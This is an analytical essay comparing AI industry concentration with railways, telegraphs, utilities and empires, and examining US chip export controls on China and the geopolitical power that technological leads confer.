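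A rival with the same research bill as Anthropic and a tenth of its revenue would have spent $3.64 on research for every dollar it earned. Unlike the cost of railway track, Anthropic's research costs are not fixed. They rose about fivefold in a year, because a developer that stops improving its models loses customers to those that continue. This rivalry can keep newcomers out even while the market grows quickly.

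### Network effects

A service has a network effect when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. A telegraph company with *n* offices can connect n(n − 1)/2 pairs of places, so one company with 100 offices can connect 4,950 pairs. Two separate companies with 50 offices each can connect only 2,450 pairs in total.

Western Union grew by taking over other American telegraph companies. In 1866 it absorbed its two largest remaining rivals and gained control of most of the country's network. Customers benefited from a single company that could carry a message across the continent, but they had few alternatives if it charged too much. Besides the network effect, Western Union had the advantage of exclusive rights, granted by many railways, to put up wires beside their tracks.

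Network effects need not favour the largest company if competitors carry each other's messages, because a customer of the smallest can then reach everyone, as with email today. AI models have weaker network effects than the telegraph did. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a contract gains little from other people using the same chatbot. The effect is stronger for chips, because programmers write software for the most popular design, which makes other designs less attractive.

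### Chokepoints and exclusive deals

A railway could have power over a farmer or a small manufacturer without holding a national monopoly. As the business blog Digital Tonto points out, many towns had only one line, and a business that could not get a freight rate from it was effectively ruined.

Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company, used this chokepoint against its competitors without owning it. Railways gave the company secret rebates on the published charge for carrying its oil. In 1872 Standard joined the South Improvement Company, a scheme under which the railways would also pay the favoured refiners for every barrel their competitors shipped. If the published rate was $2 a barrel and the rebate and the payment were $1 each, a favoured refiner would pay $1 to ship a barrel and would also receive $1 of the $2 that a competitor paid. Oil producers' protests ended the scheme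 before it took effect, but by then Standard had bought most of its competitors in Cleveland.

A railway saves money when a customer fills whole trains on a regular schedule, so some of Standard Oil's ordinary rebates may have reflected lower costs. Those savings don't justify a railway paying Standard Oil for oil that a competitor shipped. When a cloud company gives one AI developer better terms than another, regulators face the same question of whether lower costs justify the difference.

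### Holding companies

Power stations and wires have high fixed costs, so one supplier can usually provide a city's electricity at lower cost than two. This explains local monopolies, but not control over a wider area. By the 1920s, a few people controlled power companies in many American states through holding companies, which exist to own controlling shares in other companies.

Suppose a group of power companies has $100 million in assets, half of it paid for with bonds and half with voting shares. A majority of the shares costs just over $25 million. If a holding company raises that sum in the same way, someone can control the holding company with about $6.3 million. Another holding company on top reduces the sum to about $1.6 million. Each layer also adds debt, so a modest fall in the power companies' earnings can wipe out the layers above them.

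Samuel Insull built the most famous of these empires and lost it in 1932. Its collapse cost investors more than $2 billion, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, an essay for Princeton University's technology policy centre. Regional monopolies survived under public ownership or regulation.

### Railway crashes and consolidation

American railway companies borrowed heavily to build lines before there was enough traffic to pay for them. Construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896 (Fortune, 2026). Spending reached $400 million a year in the early 1870s, nearly 5 per cent of GDP. When investors stopped buying railway bonds in the panic of 1873, many companies went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's largest banks (EconoFact).

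A crash favours people who still have money or credit, because they can buy a failed railway's tracks for much less than the tracks cost to build. In the earlier example, a railway that cost $100 million and carried 50 million units had an average cost of $3 per unit. Someone who buys it for $20 million has an average cost of $1.40 and can make a profit at the price that ruined the first owner.

The banker J.P. Morgan's syndicate combined bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of American railway mileage, as Kshirsagar points out. He dates the consolidation from the crash of 1873, but the Southern Railway was formed in 1894, after the second great crash. Alhambra Partners, an investment adviser, estimates that about a quarter of all railways went bankrupt after each crash. Bankruptcies explain only part of the consolidation,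 because the seven groups took three decades to form and also bought lines that were still solvent.

### A century of data on large firms

These cases all come from industries that became concentrated, so they cannot show how common concentration is. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) avoids that problem by measuring the share of assets and sales held by the top businesses across the American economy. It finds that concentration rose persistently over the century, with larger increases in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

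The study links this trend to technology only by correlation. In its working-paper version, concentration rose more in industries with greater technological intensity and higher fixed costs. Output also grew faster in industries where concentration rose more. This pattern fits the idea that large firms became cheaper to run relative to small ones, but not a simple story in which monopolists restrict supply to raise prices.

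Ma's summary of the research, *New Data Shows the Rise of Corporate Concentration in the US*, lists the rival explanations for rising concentration since the 1980s: information technology, regulation, globalisation, low interest rates and demographics. Concentration was already rising decades earlier, so none of these recent changes can explain the whole trend. But the century of data cannot establish that a particular technology caused it. The data are also weak evidence of power over customers, because a large national company may still face strong competition in every town where it operates.

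### Chips and cloud computing

AI depends on several layers of industry, some more concentrated than others. The bottom layer consists of the companies that design and make chips. Cloud companies put the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train and run models, and other firms build applications on the models.

*How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, puts Nvidia's share of the graphics processors used to train language models at about 92 per cent. Nvidia's share of all AI chips must be lower, because Amazon and Google design other kinds. Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, although it does not disclose how much of its work runs on each. But a developer that switches from one designer to another may still depend on the same factories.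 An earlier draft by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh describes the production chain as highly concentrated, from chip design to the machines that print the circuits, and names the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as an example of geographical risk.

A serious competitor in cloud computing would have to invest heavily, judging by what large technology companies already spend. Together, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects the total to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the companies' combined cash flow from operations for the first time. West (2026) testified to the US Senate that four of them, all except Oracle, spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 per cent more than a year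 earlier. These figures don't measure market share, and some of the capacity is for the companies' own products.

Cloud companies also own parts of the developers that buy from them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and that both, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) argues that such arrangements tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. It cites a 2025 staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, which found that these arrangements can also make it harder for independent developers and new cloud companies to compete.

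Kshirsagar makes a similar argument, describing Anthropic as a subordinate partner of Amazon. Anthropic's later contracts do not fit that description well. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) lists commitments of about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $44.9 billion to Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX. With four large suppliers, Anthropic has more bargaining power than a refiner with one railway. But few customers could sign contracts this large, and Anthropic tells investors that its reliance on a small group of suppliers is a risk.

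### Is AI investment larger than the railway boom?

Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* and other press reports compare data centres with the railways, using figures from Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. In the paper, a campus that draws 200 megawatts of power costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment, $2.2 billion on the building and $0.4 billion on power infrastructure. At that rate, a gigawatt, five times as much power, costs about $41 billion.

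He estimates that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032:

183 × $41 billion ≈ $7.5 trillion

Developers will also have begun spending on another 118 gigawatts due for completion after 2032. In total he projects $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of GDP a year. According to Prospect magazine, his figure for railways is 2.24 per cent between 1870 and 1890.

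Most of this investment has not happened yet, and the projection is sensitive to its assumptions. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that developers will complete only about 55 per cent of the projects under way or planned, according to Prospect. His estimate rose by a quarter in six months, from $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 per cent of GDP, in his draft of March 2026. The comparison with railways also depends on which years are compared. Railway spending peaked at nearly 5 per cent of GDP in the early 1870s, which was higher than his projected average for AI.

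Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that AI would need to bring in $3.5 trillion of revenue in 2032, or 8.8 per cent of GDP, for the investments to pay off. Prospect compares this to what Americans spend on food. A large shortfall could cause a bust like those of the railways.

Companies do not always own the data centres they use. Meta sold 80 per cent of Hyperion, a data centre project of about $30 billion, to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion. Meta remains the only tenant. As with Insull's holding companies, outside investors pay for assets that one company controls, although Meta's control comes from a lease rather than voting shares. Dispersed ownership of data centres is therefore poor evidence that control of computing is dispersed.

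### Competition among models

Market share shifts much faster among makers of models than among makers of chips. Frey wrote in 2025 that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 70 per cent of the commercial market for language models. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier. Its growth then slowed to 45 per cent between the second and third quarters. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to disappointing models and to competition from OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra had impressed users. Customers who can switch when a better model appears depend less on any one supplier than farmers served by a single railway did.

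The cost of using AI is also falling. According to Anthropic, its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5 because it has a lower price and is more efficient. In an industry with high fixed costs, falling prices can start a price war that only the largest firms survive. But Anthropic says it preserved its profit margins, which suggests it was passing on savings, not selling at a loss.

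Open-weight models further limit the leading companies' power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose reasoning was comparable to that of o1, which OpenAI had first previewed four months earlier. When the lag is this short, the developer of a closed model has to keep improving it to stay ahead. A business that can make do with the abilities of a few months ago can use an open-weight model instead of buying from the leading developers.

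Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that open models are a sufficient remedy. The best closed models may keep or extend their lead, and companies may need a lot of capital to profit from open ones. Being a few months behind the best closed models makes little difference to a firm that summarises insurance claims, but it could be decisive for one trying to find a security flaw before an attacker does.

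AI developers can compete with one another while a few firms control chips and cloud computing, because every developer needs computing power. Suppose five developers each have a fifth of the market and all buy from one chipmaker. Customers can bargain by threatening to switch developers, but the developers have no other chipmaker to switch to. If one developer fails, the chipmaker sells to whoever takes over that developer's customers. Fiercer competition may increase the chipmaker's sales, since each developer has to train larger models to keep up. Open-weight models don't remove this dependence, because someone still has to buy or rent the hardware that runs them.

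Applications are the least concentrated layer. American companies spent $37 billion on generative AI software in 2025, much of it on a wide variety of tools, and there were nearly 40,000 AI start-ups, according to Mint's *Meta's Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026). But cloud companies and model developers also sell applications. Kshirsagar points out that they can see how heavily customers use their models and for what, and can then launch competing products. Railways were less able to compete with their customers in this way, because they could not easily tell which farms were most profitable and few could have run one.

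### Would a bust make the largest firms larger?

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that the railway pattern could recur, with dominant firms absorbing their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. By late November 2026, chip shares had fallen about 40 per cent from their June peak and the newly listed Anthropic was trading below its initial price, according to *Off the Rails* (2026), from the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily. These falls may or may not lead to bankruptcies.

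Large companies were already taking over smaller ones before any crash. In 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million to license the technology of the start-up Inflection, in a deal that also brought Inflection's chief executive to Microsoft. Google made similar deals with Character.AI for $2.7 billion and Windsurf for $2.4 billion. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired some of its executives. A Mint columnist says these deals are a way to avoid competition reviews, and expects such companies to become cheaper if confidence in AI falls.

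Kshirsagar argues that an AI bust would be worse for the public than the railway, electricity and telecoms busts were. The tracks, power stations and cables left from those busts lasted for decades, and their owners could not capture most of the gains from using them. A farmer, for example, paid for freight by weight and distance, and kept the extra profit from reaching a larger market. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at only one to three years, so a newcomer could not build a business on a failed company's equipment. Regulators also eventually limited what railways and electricity suppliers could charge, but they have not limited cloud companies' prices in this way.

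The argument about prices is stronger than the one about chips. Standard Oil's rebates show that railways favoured some customers before regulation took effect, so the later protection came from law, not from the technology. But equipment may last longer than Kshirsagar suggests. Anthropic has signed five-year leases for Google's chips. The buildings and power connections make up about a third of a campus's cost and should outlast several generations of chips. Short-lived chips can also help a newcomer, because established firms have to replace theirs too.

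A crash would strengthen the largest companies only if they came through it with money to spend. Jay Cooke's bank was a leading financier of the American railways, and its failure set off the panic of 1873. The largest cloud companies are far richer than Cooke was, but their investment now exceeds the cash their businesses generate. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the ratings agency Moody's that these companies had committed $970 billion to leases, including $660 billion that did not appear on their balance sheets. Their stakes in AI developers would also lose value in a crash. Sharma points out that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and a fall in Anthropic's value would reduce Amazon's earnings.

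### Does concentration slow invention?

Frey argues that concentrated control could prevent AI from delivering its promised productivity gains. In his view, large coordinated organisations are good at improving a known technology, but breakthroughs require many independent people to try ideas that an established organisation might reject. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite but fell behind in computing, where its planned science city of Zelenograd could not match the competing firms of Silicon Valley. Japanese companies put about two thirds of their research into better processes. This helped Japanese car workers become 17 per cent more productive than American ones by 1980, but it was less useful when the most important inventions were in software.

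These comparisons are suggestive, but the countries differed in many ways besides concentration. The Soviet Union lacked competing computer firms, but it also lacked market prices and free movement of people. There are also counterexamples. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947, when its parent company, AT&T, had a near monopoly on American telephone service. A monopolist can afford research that a small firm cannot, though it may have less reason to sell the results quickly if they threaten its existing business.

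Frey's evidence from AI itself is out of date. He cited language models' scores of about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, as a sign that making models larger was not enough. Later models have scored far higher, but developers had also changed their methods by then, so the higher scores do not prove that size alone was enough.

His case is stronger for the firms that build on AI than for the developers of the models, and those firms' inventions may bring much of AI's benefit. A software company has less reason to spend years on a new product if the supplier of its model can see the demand for it, copy it and raise the price of access. Open-weight models reduce this danger because a company can run them on its own computers without showing the developer how it uses them.

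## When does a technological lead become power over other states?

A company that controls a chokepoint can raise prices or refuse a customer. If the company has to obey its home government, that government can use the chokepoint against another country. A country can also gain power from a technology that nobody controls, by adopting it faster and more widely than its rivals, so that its economy produces more and its army fights better. In either case, the advantage lasts only until rivals find a substitute or catch up.

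### Watching the traffic and cutting rivals off

In 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and threatened to punish foreign companies that did business with Iran, even those with no presence in America. Ordinary sanctions restrict a country's own trade, but these could restrict trade between two other countries, because their banks relied on financial networks within American reach. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, trace this kind of power to the shape of the networks.

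Network effects concentrate most traffic in a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for profit or efficiency, but the hubs also become a political tool for any state with authority over them. The state can read what passes through a hub, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could watch everyone else. It can also shut a rival out of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

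A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that allow it to collect information from the hub or cut other states off from it. Banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that linked some 11,000 institutions by 2016. When its European allies agreed, the United States could obtain SWIFT's records and have a country's banks excluded. The internet is also centralised, since about 97 per cent of the traffic between continents runs through roughly 300 cables. However, American law let the government demand data from internet companies but not order them to disconnect another state.

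These two histories show how the mechanism works, but they cannot show how often control of a hub produces power, because Farrell and Newman chose networks that were already important to American security policy.

### Britain's telegraph cables

British firms laid most of the early submarine telegraph cables, and in 1892 two thirds of the world's cable, by length, was British (Headrick and Griset, 2001, *Submarine Telegraph Cables*). Britain had the industry and the capital, and its colonies supplied customers and landing sites for the cables. The government also gave subsidies, and in 1902 it joined Canada, Australia and New Zealand to complete an entirely British line around the world. Germany wanted a link to North America that did not depend on Britain. The British government tried to stop the Azores from becoming a rival hub for Atlantic traffic, but a German company eventually allied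 with an American one and laid a cable from the islands to New York.

Germany lost its independent cable link within hours of Britain's entry into the First World War. According to the naval historian Boyd in *The security of subsea cables*, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned British strategy, had approved a scheme in 1912 to cut all of Germany's main international cables. Early on 5 August 1914, the cable ship Alert hooked the German lines in the English Channel and cut them. Germany could not easily do the same to Britain. An enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford.

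Britain cut Germany's cables in World War One mainly to stop it from communicating, but soon found that it could also read what Germany sent. German diplomats had to use neutral countries' cables that passed through British territory, where officials could demand a copy of every message. According to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*, 180 censors in British offices handled 50,000 messages a day, and another 400 worked at 120 stations overseas. The censors also read commercial telegrams, and the historian Dunley describes the result as a database of world trade, which helped Britain seize suspect cargoes and blacklist firms that dealt with Germany.

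Britain also gained influence over what neutral countries read. In the weeks before the war, about a third of American newspaper stories on the crisis came from Germany. In the year after the cables were cut, Allied sources supplied 70 per cent of the war stories on American front pages, and never more than 4 per cent came directly from Germany. A shared language does not explain such a sudden change, though it might explain why Americans preferred British news. Dunley adds that American readers knew about the censorship and remained sceptical, so these figures measure control over the supply of news, not over opinion.

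The most famous message Britain intercepted was the Zimmermann telegram of January 1917, in which the German foreign secretary proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war. According to the encyclopaedia EHNE, it travelled from Berlin to Copenhagen, under the North Sea to Britain and across the Atlantic on British cables. Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking unit, deciphered it, and Britain passed it to Washington. President Wilson cited it on 2 April when he asked Congress to declare war. The telegram was one of several causes. Germany had also resumed unrestricted submarine warfare against neutral shipping, and Wilson might have asked for war without the telegram.

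Cutting cables gave Britain information only because it controlled the lines that remained. If Germany had kept another route, Britain would have blocked some messages and learned nothing from the rest. Britain also needed a navy to protect and repair its own cables. Germany cut lines in the Baltic and Black Seas to isolate Russia, but Britain laid new ones around northern Norway. Until the last year of the war, Germany left the Allied transatlantic cables alone because it judged that it needed them as much as its enemies did.

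Germany developed wireless telegraphy partly in response to Britain's hold over the cables, as Farrell and Newman point out. No other country could cut a wireless link, but any enemy with a receiver could pick up the signals. Britain's Room 40 deciphered about 15,000 German naval and diplomatic messages, according to the US Department of Defense. From the late 1920s shortwave radio displaced cables for most long-distance traffic, ending British control of the cables after about half a century.

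### Leading industries or wide adoption?

An older school of thought holds that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. The first firms in these industries earn monopoly profits, which pay for further inventions and for armed forces. On this view, a power transition begins soon after a major invention, and the country whose firms lead the new industry wins.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies and arrive decades after their invention, once many industries have adopted them. The country that benefits most is the one that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers and connects them with the firms that could use their skills, even if another country invented the technology or exports more of it.

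The two theories imply different outcomes for the decades before 1914. German firms dominated synthetic dyes and much of the chemical industry, which on the older view should have made Germany the leading economy, but the United States rose further. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing, and to the many colleges that taught mechanical engineering. He makes a similar argument about the 1980s and 1990s, when Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but used computers less widely across its economy than the United States did.

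Diffusion explains these cases better than leadership in a few industries does, but there are only a handful of power transitions, and Ding knew how each had ended. Other causes could also account for the results. America had a far larger home market and more natural resources than Germany, and Japan's growth collapsed after a property and stock market crash. The two theories are hard to separate for computing because American firms dominated software and microprocessors, and American businesses also led in using them.

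### Electricity and submarines

Ding and Dafoe's study of electricity applies the same reasoning to war. They predicted that a general-purpose technology should favour countries that are already strong in it if armies have to draw on civilian engineers, suppliers and power networks. They were responding to the scholars Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, who expected such technologies to narrow the gap between strong and weak armies because private firms develop them and sell them widely. Ding and Dafoe also predicted that the technology would affect war in many small ways and increase the output of weapons factories, and that its largest effects would take decades to arrive.

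Electricity fitted these predictions. Its military uses were searchlights, telephones, radio and the equipment that aimed naval guns, rather than the electric rays that writers in the 1880s and 1890s imagined sweeping the battlefield. Electric factories also helped to mass-produce weapons in both world wars. Although the dynamo dated from 1866, the leading armed forces did not adopt the main applications widely until just before 1914. The armed forces themselves caused part of the delay. The US Navy, for example, could have had radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully because senior officers feared losing their authority at sea.

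Armed forces also had to compete with industry for skilled people. An electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month before the war, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army built its coastal forts to run on direct current but later switched to alternating current because civilian power companies had done so and a separate system was expensive to maintain.

Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia to test whether industrial strength mattered. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, and Japan sent a delegation in 1877 to learn from the military's experts on electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical company and relied on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian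 armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened to its unencrypted orders and captured 100,000 men.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia came closer to Britain in submarines than in electricity, so being poorer or worse organised in general does not explain Russia's electrical gap. Submarines appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses, so a navy needed only a small group of specialists. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any abroad, and in 1912 it launched the first submarine that could lay mines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships and Russia's Bars class sank eight.

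The comparison is better evidence than the electricity case alone, but the control is imperfect. The Russian army failed at Tannenberg, while the navy operated the submarines, so a difference between the two services could produce the same pattern. The Baltic figures don't compare the two fleets either, because Britain sent only a small flotilla there. Germany would have been a harder test than Russia because its electrical industry was stronger than Britain's, so Ding and Dafoe's argument implies that its armed forces should have gained more from electricity.

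They infer from this history that AI will change war mainly through logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing, rather than through a single decisive weapon. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main effects might not come until around the 2050s. They also expect a wide base of AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers. They present these inferences as an initial guide, because they have only one case and AI differs from electricity in important ways. The date is their weakest conclusion, because electrification required new power stations, wires and factory layouts, whereas an army can run AI software on computers and networks it already has. The army would still have to retrain its staff and persuade its officers, which can take a long time, as the navy's delay over radio shows.

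### What did the nuclear monopoly buy?

Nuclear weapons are closer to the submarine than to electricity, because a state can build them without a strong civilian industry in the same field. A poorer rival can therefore catch up by concentrating its scientists and money on one project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American intelligence had estimated that 1953 was the most likely date.

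During those four years the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, but it won few concessions with them. The Soviet Union consolidated communist rule in Eastern Europe, rejected American proposals for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. It lifted the blockade in 1949 after the Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure. President Truman later claimed to have sent an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, although nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

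In their 2013 article *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined a dataset of more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. Nuclear states were no more likely than others to get their way, even after the researchers accounted for differences in the kinds of dispute in which states made threats. They argue that targets doubt nuclear threats because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and because using one over a limited demand would harm the attacker more than winning the demand would benefit it.

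Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion the same year in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its aims. He argues that both sides risk a war that neither wants, and that the state that would suffer less in such a war is willing to run a greater risk.

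The two findings can both be true because the studies define success differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a success only when a threat made the target give something up. Kroenig counted any crisis in which a state achieved its basic goals, which could mean keeping what it already had. His 52 pairings contain fewer than 52 independent events, because one crisis can supply several pairings. They also exclude the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, since both states had to have nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's work is more relevant to that period because it includes threats by nuclear states against countries without the bomb. It supports the view that a lead in destructive power is more useful for defending an existing position than for forcing a rival to change course.

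### When a lead brought conquest

The European empires of the nineteenth century are the clearest example of a group of states using a technological lead to rule others. The historian Daniel Headrick described how they did it in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Steamboats carried guns up rivers that sailing ships could not navigate. Quinine reduced deaths from malaria, which killed most of the Europeans on an 1832 expedition up the Niger but no one on an 1854 expedition that took the drug regularly. Rapid-firing rifles and machine guns allowed small forces to defeat large armies. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian force killed about 11,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than 50 men.

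In China, steam power gave Britain control of a chokepoint. In 1842, British ships fought their way up the Yangtze to its junction with the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government accepted British terms within weeks.

The same lead gave much less power in other places. In January 1842, Afghan fighters destroyed a British force as it retreated from Kabul through mountains that steamships could not reach. Headrick later argued in *Power over Peoples* that a technology that gives mastery over one environment may be useless in another. Opponents could also acquire the weapons. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery from European suppliers and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, two years before Omdurman.

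A book about the technologies of successful empires is prone to selection bias because it focuses on successes, but the failures in Afghanistan and Ethiopia help show what success required. In the successful conquests, the invaders could use their technology where the fighting took place, and the defenders lacked the time or money to obtain it. Rifles and steamboats also suited small wars, because a government could use them to take a town or hold a river without the risk and devastation of a nuclear strike. The technological lead made conquest cheaper for states that already wanted colonies.

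### Who controls the chokepoints for AI chips?

The United States has authority over the design of AI chips through American companies such as Nvidia. TSMC manufactures the chips in Taiwan, partly with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. American export law covers many foreign products made with American technology, but Washington still needs cooperation from the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands. China has its own chokepoint because it refines most of the rare earth metals used in electronics and weapons.

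Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports to China of both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, but the rules have changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for China. American officials blocked its sale there in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. According to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025), Beijing then reportedly told Chinese firms not to buy it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, sales of the H200, a chip about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that the American government takes a 25 per cent cut.

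Chinese companies got around the controls by legally renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, especially in Malaysia, and by using chips smuggled into China. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips abroad supply 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggled ones 22 per cent. Enforcement was thin, with only eight American export-control officers for the whole world in 2025. According to an indictment, one company sent servers to China and showed an officer dummy servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse, with stickers peeled from the real ones.

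A rule issued in November 2026 makes it much harder for Chinese-owned firms to rent computing power on American AI chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere now need an American licence to give these firms more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one. Shipments of advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, also need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

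The possible effect can be estimated from figures in the German investors' article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). It puts China's computing power at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, with another 1.3 million expected in 2027, about half of them rented abroad. If the rule ended all remote rental and nothing replaced it, the total at the end of 2027 would be:

1.7 − (0.24 × 1.7) + (0.5 × 1.3) ≈ 1.9 million

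That is about a third less than the 3 million expected without the rule, but still more than China had a year earlier. The true reduction will probably be smaller, because the rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media use, and some operators may obtain licences or turn to smuggling.

Washington's own chip export approvals could outweigh the new restriction. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. An H200 counts about the same as an H100 under the November rule's measure of computing power. If most of the approved chips were H200s and all of them arrived, they would provide about twice as much computing power as China rents abroad. However, the approved chips may not all be delivered, and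 Chinese officials have discouraged purchases.

So far the controls have made computing scarcer and harder to use for Chinese developers but have not stopped them from building competitive models. Researchers in both countries estimate that American models lead by roughly six months, according to Mint. That figure alone does not show what the controls achieved, since nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* also reports that several Chinese laboratories are lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year or more. This is more direct evidence of a shortage, though it comes from press reports in the first weeks after the rule.

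The United States can also use its position to monitor where chips are and who uses them. Nvidia has built software that could reveal which country a chip is in, and Congress is considering a bill to require location checks, which the company opposes. The November rule requires data centres to find out who owns their customers. Britain gained information in 1914 by forcing German messages onto lines it controlled, but American restrictions could have the opposite effect. A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia may switch to smuggled or Chinese ones, about which American officials know less.

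### Have the controls spurred Chinese substitutes?

Chinese firms have worked harder on their own AI chips since 2022. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* says Huawei's Ascend 910C performs worse than Nvidia's chips but is increasingly serviceable for training and running models. It also reports that Nvidia lost its entire share of the Chinese market during the freeze on sales. Huawei has since announced that its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, though it has yet to show it can make the chip in quantity.

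American export controls are only part of the reason China is developing its own chips. China was already investing heavily in chipmaking before 2022, and Beijing has steered firms towards domestic chips even when Washington allowed them to buy American ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had an obvious commercial interest in looser rules, said in 2025 that China was only "nanoseconds behind" and warned that American controls and Chinese policy together would strengthen its chip industry. Still, the controls gave Chinese developers a reason to accept worse domestic chips, and their orders give Huawei the income and experience to improve them. British control of telegraph cables similarly gave Germany a reason to turn to wireless before 1914.

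Restrictions on chipmaking equipment hinder this substitution. Huawei can design a chip without American help, but its manufacturers cannot buy the most advanced machines to make it. American officials appear to have recognised the trade-off between the two policies. Tom's Hardware reports that they approved H200 sales partly in the hope that access to good foreign chips would slow China's effort to replace them.

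If Ding is right, the six-month gap between models matters less than how many Chinese factories, hospitals and army units use AI. The gap would matter more if a lead in AI could widen by itself, as some people argue. The controls exempt recommendation systems, and businesses can adopt many other commercial uses with models that are a few months old. But every use of a model requires computing power, so a prolonged shortage of chips would slow adoption as well as research. The controls would then affect the long-term balance of power mainly by making AI expensive for ordinary Chinese users, although Washington designed them to hold back the most advanced models.

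## Do these technologies strengthen governments against their own citizens?

Governments can use communications technology to persuade their citizens or to watch them. Broadcasting to a million people costs little more than broadcasting to a thousand, and software can search messages that once would have taken hundreds of clerks to read. Both uses depend on who controls the technology. A radio station benefits whoever chooses its programmes, and a phone network helps people organise protests unless the government can block their calls or find out who made them.

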